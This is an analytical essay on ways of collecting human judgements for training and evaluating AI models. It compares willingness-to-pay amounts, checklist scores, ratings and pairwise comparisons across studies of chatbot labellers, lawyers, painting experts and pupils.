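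Whitfill and Slocum measured how strongly people preferred one answer to another by asking for their willingness to pay. A labeller, a person hired to judge training data, saw two answers, put the better one on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Economists often use this question because $5 is five times as much as $1, whereas a 5 on a five-point scale doesn't mean five times as good as a 1.

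The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, on conversations from the Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In an example with a high value of 6.34, someone had asked for common data structures, and one answer listed them while the other was only the error message "#NAME?". In an example with a low value of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was more formal and informative. Those values make sense, but two examples are too few to judge the quality of the rest.

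Labellers reported that adding an amount made each judgement take roughly 6 to 10% longer. The figure is anecdotal, but a small increase is plausible because the labeller has already read both answers. At that rate, the time for 100 plain comparisons would be enough for 91 to 94 comparisons with amounts.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and another only on which answer was better, and used both to predict amounts they had held back. The model trained on the amounts had a 56% lower average squared error. They take this as evidence that the amounts contain real information, because they would expect similar errors if the amounts were only noise.

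That conclusion is too strong. The test measured how well the models predicted the amounts, and only one of them had been trained on amounts. Even if the labellers had entered random sums, a model trained on those sums could learn to guess close to the average every time, which could easily beat a model whose numbers had never represented money. A better test would be whether the amounts predict some other judgement, such as which of two whole models the labeller would choose.

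### Does strength of preference lead to better choices?

In one small-scale experiment, two models differed on only three questions, few enough for a labeller to compare the models as a whole. The method that used amounts chose the model the labeller preferred, or one the labeller liked equally, in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for the method that used only comparisons. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the amounts led to an acceptable choice 92% of the time and the comparisons 33%.

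This is the best evidence in the paper that the amounts are meaningful, because it checks them against a different question. It also suggests that plain comparisons usually give the right answer. Whitfill and Slocum disclose that they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat exaggerated.

In a second experiment, a computer supplied the preferences and their strengths. The model trained with strengths earned about 50% more reward than the one trained without them. The strengths contained no human error, so the result shows how useful perfect information would be. With the robots, by contrast, exact scores did worse than comparisons, although Whitfill and Slocum used differences between two answers and a different training method.

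The third experiment trained a chatbot on the labellers' real amounts. The first five rows of the table give the share of cases in which the trained chatbot favoured the labeller's preferred answer. Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
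| Pairs weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but they seem to have changed which ones. The model did better on important differences and worse on style, as Whitfill and Slocum wanted. However, both models scored close to 50% on all pairs, about the same as guessing, and the researchers give no margins of error. With other values of one training setting, the first figure for the model trained on amounts ranged from 34% to 65%. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

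### Five people and no real money

Nobody paid the amounts they named, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual willingness to pay did not differ greatly. If everyone exaggerates by the same factor, training is unaffected because the proportions between amounts stay the same. It would matter if people exaggerated more for some things than for others. For example, they might name a large sum for avoiding a medical error because it seems the responsible answer, but state what they would really pay for better spelling.

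Only five labellers provided the amounts, some of them undergraduates and others freelancers with experience of this work. In the training data, only one person judged each pair. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. If that figure refers to which answer was better, chance would give about 50%. It doesn't show whether two labellers would name similar amounts, which is the main thing to know about a new scale. The researchers also didn't report whether the same labeller would name a similar amount a week later.

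Mock jurors who largely agreed on how to rank cases still set very different dollar amounts, so there is good reason to worry that amounts given by different people aren't comparable. Whitfill and Slocum mention three features of their method that should make its amounts more comparable than the jurors' were.

Each person's amounts are divided by that person's standard deviation. If Ann would pay $1, $2 and $9 for three improvements, and Ben would pay 20 times as much for each, both end up with 0.28, 0.56 and 2.53. Unlike jurors, these labellers gave about 5,000 judgements each on average, enough to estimate each person's standard deviation well.

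Extreme amounts could still distort the scaled values. If Ann had entered $900 instead of $9, her other two amounts would shrink to less than 0.01 after scaling. Whitfill and Slocum report that very large values were rare after scaling, so this may not have happened often. Neither scaling nor any other calculation on the amounts can correct for people having different ideas of a good answer. Goldberger and Rudi point out that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators.

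### A pair in view and a fixed budget

The labeller also sees both answers and judges only the difference between them, so they don't have to decide how good a single answer is. Evidence from AI judges suggests that seeing a second answer can make scores more accurate. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of answers in 47 languages, models scored answers more accurately when they saw two at once, even though they had detailed instructions for scoring each one. Showing them a few scored examples instead of a second answer helped much less.

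Seeing two answers together can also draw attention to the wrong things. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), another study of AI judges, found that comparing answers made small differences in tone or style count for more. Comparisons could also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Neither study tested people, but people tend to favour longer answers, so it is plausible that style would sway their comparisons too.

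Showing the labeller a pair of answers solves only part of the problem for Whitfill and Slocum, who also need amounts that are comparable between questions. They need to weigh the price of avoiding the medical error against the price of better spelling, but the labeller never sees those two improvements together. People who judge a spelling mistake alone may compare it with other spelling mistakes and name a high price for a bad one. Similarly, mock jurors awarded more for a fraud than for a child's injury until they saw both cases.

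A fixed budget could address this. If Ann had $100 to divide among the three improvements in the earlier example, she would have to decide how much each one matters relative to the others. She might put $98 on the medical advice and $1 on each of the others. Everyone would have the same total, so nobody could name an enormous sum or start from their own private level. But the amounts would then depend on what else was on the list. If the list had three medical errors, each might get only about $33, so an organiser would need to include some of the same items on every list to compare amounts between lists.

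Whitfill and Slocum describe a budget in the caption to their example, but the instructions they report for the labellers don't mention one, and they list it as future work in their conclusion. The data therefore probably don't show whether a budget helps. For some judgements, they instead gave one improvement a value of 1 and asked people to value the others relative to it. The published data include both these relative values and values in dollars.

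Kirk and colleagues asked participants who had talked to all four chatbots how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from $0 to $10. The payments were hypothetical, but participants first had to answer questions to show that they understood the procedure. The average amounts put the chatbots in the same order as the ratings. In 72.3% of cases, the chatbot a participant would pay the most for was also the one they rated highest, which was closer agreement than between any other two methods in the study.

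The study suggests non-experts can give sensible prices when the range is limited and the alternatives are side by side. But the prices added little information beyond the ratings. The prices of the two best chatbots differed by 10 cents a week, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, while the difference in their ratings was just significant. The participants also priced whole chatbots, which they had used for several minutes, so the study doesn't show whether they could price the difference between a medical error and a spelling mistake.

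## Lawyers and aesthetic experts as judges

Lack of expertise may not be the only reason people give noisy scores, since professional translators agreed little even when they marked individual errors. Two studies from 2026 asked experts to judge work in their own field using both numeric scores and comparisons.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge texts that an AI model had written for 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for a first interview. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10). The tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for law firms. Legal experts wrote a checklist of 2 to 26 items for each task. Items added points for content, structure and style, and deducted them for faults such as invented facts.

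### Three levels of legal work

Legal texts rarely have a right answer to check them against. The outcome of a case is also weak evidence of quality, because a strong argument can fail on bad facts. The researchers therefore produced texts whose quality ranking they believed they knew. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, the same instructions each time except for one setting, which asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work. This setting controlled depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance together. The model wrote 50 versions of each task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

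For each task, a lawyer received one text from each level. On alternate tasks, the lawyer scored all three texts with the checklist. On the others, the lawyer saw the three possible pairs and chose the better text in each. This produced 1,539 checklist scores and 1,530 comparisons.

The researchers measured success in two ways. First, they counted how often a single judgement put the higher-level text ahead, with equal checklist scores counting as half. Second, they pooled all the lawyers' judgements of a task, by averaging the checklist scores or fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons, and calculated the rank correlation between the resulting order of the three levels and the correct order. The correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed.

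| | Checklist scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements favouring the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

### How pooling turns a small gap into a large one

The first two rows describe the same judgements, but the advantage of comparisons looks much larger in one than in the other because pooling cancels errors that go in different directions. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels within a task. If each lawyer independently had a 67% chance of being right, a majority of the 17 would be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each had a 54% chance. The real results were similar, with pooled comparisons putting 91% of the pairs in the right order and pooled checklists 57%.

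Pooling judgments doesn't remove an error that all the lawyers share. If a checklist gives no points for whatever makes the excellent texts better, averaging more lawyers' scores makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the omission. Pooling comparisons doesn't help either if most lawyers prefer the weaker text. The correlation of 0.908 therefore describes what a panel can do. For a client who asks one lawyer which of two memos is better, the relevant figure is 67%.

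A comparison took about 40% as long as a checklist score, whereas crowd workers had taken about as long to compare two texts as to give a single number. Checklist scoring was slow because it meant checking up to 26 items. The lawyers also saw each text in two of the three pairs, so they had already read both texts by the last comparison. Comparing two unfamiliar texts would probably have taken longer.

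Comparisons might no longer save time with a larger set of texts. *Howzat?* (2024), a study of hints for novice programmers, cites a finding that expert judges need to see each item 26 to 37 times to reach 90% reliability. For a hundred legal texts, that means 1,300 to 1,850 comparisons, which would take 42 to 59 hours at the lawyers' speed. Scoring each text once with a checklist would take about 8 hours, although a single score would be less reliable.

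### The longer text usually won

The excellent texts were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level text was longer, so a judge who knew no law could have matched the intended order far better than the lawyers did by always picking the longer text.

To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent text but replaced the shorter intermediate text with one that was longer than the excellent text by about the same amount. For example, if the excellent text had 1,000 words and the intermediate one had 500, the new intermediate text had about 1,500. The lawyers had chosen the excellent text in 70.3% of the original pairs, and they chose it in 43.7% of the new ones.

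If being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent text would win about 57% of the time at equal length, halfway between the two win rates. Length would then account for about two-thirds of the excellent text's original advantage over chance. The 57% is not far above the 54% for checklists, but they come from different sets of pairs, and the researchers didn't repeat the checklist scoring with the lengthened texts.

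The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer texts, which may cover more exceptions and risks, and the lengthened texts may have been better than the ones they replaced. But the result makes it harder to treat the intended order as correct. The other evidence for that order is also limited. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the higher-level text in 69 and 67 of 100 trials for the two pairs of neighbouring levels. Because GPT-5.4 compared texts, this check may have favoured differences that show up in comparisons.

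### A checklist total is not an overall score

Even if the intended order is right, the study doesn't show that numbers are worse than comparisons. A lawyer with a checklist makes a series of small decisions instead of saying how good the text is as a whole, and whoever wrote the checklist has already decided how much each decision counts.

The checklists may have contained the wrong items. When the researchers compared texts from different levels item by item, the texts received the same points about three-quarters of the time. The higher-level text scored higher in 13% to 14% of all comparisons and lower in 11% to 12%. In a sample of five checklists, most of the items that matched one of the six qualities concerned completeness. To separate the effect of numbers from the effect of checklists, lawyers would also have to give each text a single overall score.

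Research on students who mark each other's work suggests that this distinction matters. In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon (2015) discuss an earlier review of such studies. When students gave one overall mark, their marks correlated with tutors' marks at an average of 0.77 if they had criteria to guide them and 0.72 if they didn't. When they added up marks for separate criteria, the average correlation was only 0.53. Each figure comes from a different set of 17 or 18 studies, so something other than the format may explain the gap. However, adding up separate marks brought the students' average mark closest to the tutors', at least before the reviewers included one problematic study. Checklists can also help in other settings, as they did when judges used a list of objective points to assess therapy notes.

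A checklist takes longer than a comparison, but it shows why a text got its score. If a memo scores 14 out of 20, its author can see which points it lost, and a colleague can dispute them one by one. The firm can also use the same checklist to score next month's memo without comparing the two memos. A comparison records only which text won. Yang and colleagues suggest letting lawyers use a checklist as a guide while they compare texts.

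### More experienced lawyers did no better

The lawyers' results are also relevant to expertise, because the researchers broke them down by years of practice. The table gives the share of single judgements that favoured the higher-level text.

| Years of experience | Checklist scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 64.9% | 74.6% |
| 4 to 7 | 55.5% | 74.3% |
| 8 to 11 | 55.5% | 67.5% |
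| 12 to 15 | 51.4% | 68.6% |
| 16 to 19 | 55.0% | 63.7% |
| 20 or more | 50.6% | 55.7% |

Comparisons matched the intended order better than numeric scores did in every group, but the most experienced lawyers matched it least well in both formats. They may have been worse judges, or they may have had a different idea of excellence from the one in the prompt, for instance because they valued brevity. Without an independent measure of quality, nobody can tell which. The least experienced group had only three members, so its figures are especially uncertain.

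Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when judgements can be checked against a real outcome. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* combines studies that correlated people's judgements with the true values. In business, the average correlation was 0.36 for experts and 0.63 for students. In education, it was 0.57 for experts and 0.33 for students. Each average comes from between two and six results, and the groups didn't necessarily face the same tasks. The averages therefore don't show that students are better at business judgements, but they do make it unsafe to assume that experts are always more accurate.

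### Rating Chinese paintings from 1 to 5

A study of paintings comes closer to isolating the effect of numbers, because its judges gave ordinary ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting from fine-arts academies. The study used 50 flower-and-bird paintings, 50 landscapes and 50 figure paintings, and five specialists judged each genre. They first rated each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in pairs on the same qualities, and could call a tie.

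The raters had more help than most, with a written description of each score and reference paintings for every level always available in a side panel. Yet the experts' average scores on the five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of the variation could come from the paintings, since each group saw a different type, but the researchers had chosen good, medium and poor examples of all three types.

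The experts agreed more when they compared.

| Measure of agreement | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W, between experts' rankings | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| Kappa, on the same pairs | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 28.7% | 42.4% |

The first row favors comparisons because each expert compared every painting about 24 times on each quality but rated it only once. For the other two rows, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons of the same pairs, counting equal ratings as ties, so each format gave one judgment per pair. Comparisons still did better, but the experts had rated all the paintings before comparing them, and knowing the paintings better may have raised agreement. The experts also weren't perfectly consistent in their comparisons, repeating their answer 78% to 93% of the time when the same pair came up again.

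The gain was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour. This suggests that judges struggle most to give numeric scores when what they are judging is hard to define, although comparing had not helped crowd workers much with taglines.

The 15 experts spent about 108 hours on the comparisons and about 7 on the ratings. Getting ratings from more experts would have been a better use of the time. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.62 with ratings and 0.74 with comparisons. By the usual formula for combining judges, nine experts' ratings would give a ranking about as repeatable as five experts' comparisons, in about an eighth of the time. The researchers may also have collected more comparisons than they needed. When they tested smaller numbers of pairs using an AI model's judgements, well under the number they chose gave nearly the same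 order.

### Comparisons for the order, ratings for the level

Comparisons alone can't show whether the best landscape deserves a 5 or a 3. They also can't rank a landscape against a figure painting, because nobody compared paintings of different types. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined comparisons with numeric ratings to get both a reliable order and a meaningful scale. Conference organisers might combine them for a different reason, to save effort.

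The researchers first chose anchors, paintings whose ratings the experts nearly agreed on. For each type of painting and each quality, they looked for two anchors at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, and found three to six in total. They avoided levels 1 and 5 because scores at the ends of a scale can't vary in both directions.

They then estimated each painting's quality with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every painting starts at 1,500 points, and each comparison changes its rating:

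new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result depends on the two current ratings and is ½ when they are equal. K sets the size of the change. K starts at 32 for ordinary paintings, so when two of them have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A painting gains more for beating one rated much higher, and almost nothing for beating one rated much lower.

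Each time the program has gone through all the comparisons, it moves the anchors 15% of the way back towards fixed targets, which are 400 points apart for neighbouring levels. An anchor that has drifted 100 points from its target moves back 15. The other paintings have no targets, but their ratings depend on how they did against the anchors and against each other. After 150 rounds, a curve converts the ratings into scores between 1 and 5:

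score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b)))

Here q is the painting's Elo rating. The researchers chose a and b to bring the anchors' scores as close as possible to the experts' original ratings. They used one curve for all types and qualities.

As a check, they repeated the process with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them, so the choice of formula matters little once the anchors are in place. But both methods used the same comparisons and anchors, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are correct. The meaning of a 4 still depends on how the experts jointly interpreted it.

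The town council could use the same approach to find out whether even the best footbridge design is good enough to build. Residents could use the scale differently, as long as they gave similar scores to a few of the designs. If they didn't agree on any, the council could rank the designs but couldn't tell whether the best one was good enough.

### Pupils and experts judging mathematics

Both studies used only experts, so they can't show whether non-experts gain more from comparing. Jones and Wheadon came closer to testing this when they asked 157 pupils in three English schools, aged 13 to 15, to judge 24 answers that other pupils had written to a question about fractions. They randomly assigned 76 pupils to compare pairs of answers and 81 to score each answer from 0 ("could not be worse") to 100 ("could not be better"). They then checked both sets of results against experts' judgements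 and against the mathematics achievement of the pupils who had written the answers.

The comparisons were acceptably reliable and valid, while the scores were poor on both counts. Pupils made about 26 comparisons or 22 scores each on average, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. However, neither group had any criteria beyond "understanding of fractions". The researchers say they wouldn't recommend the scoring version for practical use and included it only to see what comparison added. Pupils could also discuss their decisions with their neighbours, so their judgements weren't fully independent.

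*Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) reports a similar result for crowd workers, who labelled educational material more accurately and agreed with each other more when they compared items than when they put them into categories. But to show that the format affects non-experts more than experts, researchers would have to randomly assign people in both groups to one of the two formats and use the same items throughout.

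The evidence is better on how the two groups differ when both make comparisons. Sims, Cox and colleagues (2020), in *Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment*, studied essays by English learners. According to a summary from the Interagency Language Roundtable, eight novice and eight experienced raters compared 60 essays that already had scores. Yang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the two groups can be about equally reliable and valid.

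Unlike novice essay raters, who can at least read the essays, some judges in Jones and Alcock's *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* lacked the relevant knowledge altogether. First-year mathematics students took a short calculus test, and 193 of them then compared pairs of one another's answers, choosing the one that showed better conceptual understanding. Twenty lecturers and postgraduates in mathematics and nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus compared the same answers. The students' ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the experts' ranking.

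The non-experts did worse than the students, according to Loughborough University's *peer assessment of conceptual understanding of mathematics* (2012), which appears to describe the same study. In interviews, experts explained their choices by the mathematics, while non-experts mostly mentioned surface features. These features were still quite informative, because students who understood the material also tended to present it clearly. Non-experts comparing answers can therefore do fairly well without following the argument, but they will probably prefer a neat wrong answer to a messy right one.

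The students knew the subject but still weren't impartial. The software accidentally showed students their own answer beside somebody else's 29 times, and every time the student chose their own.
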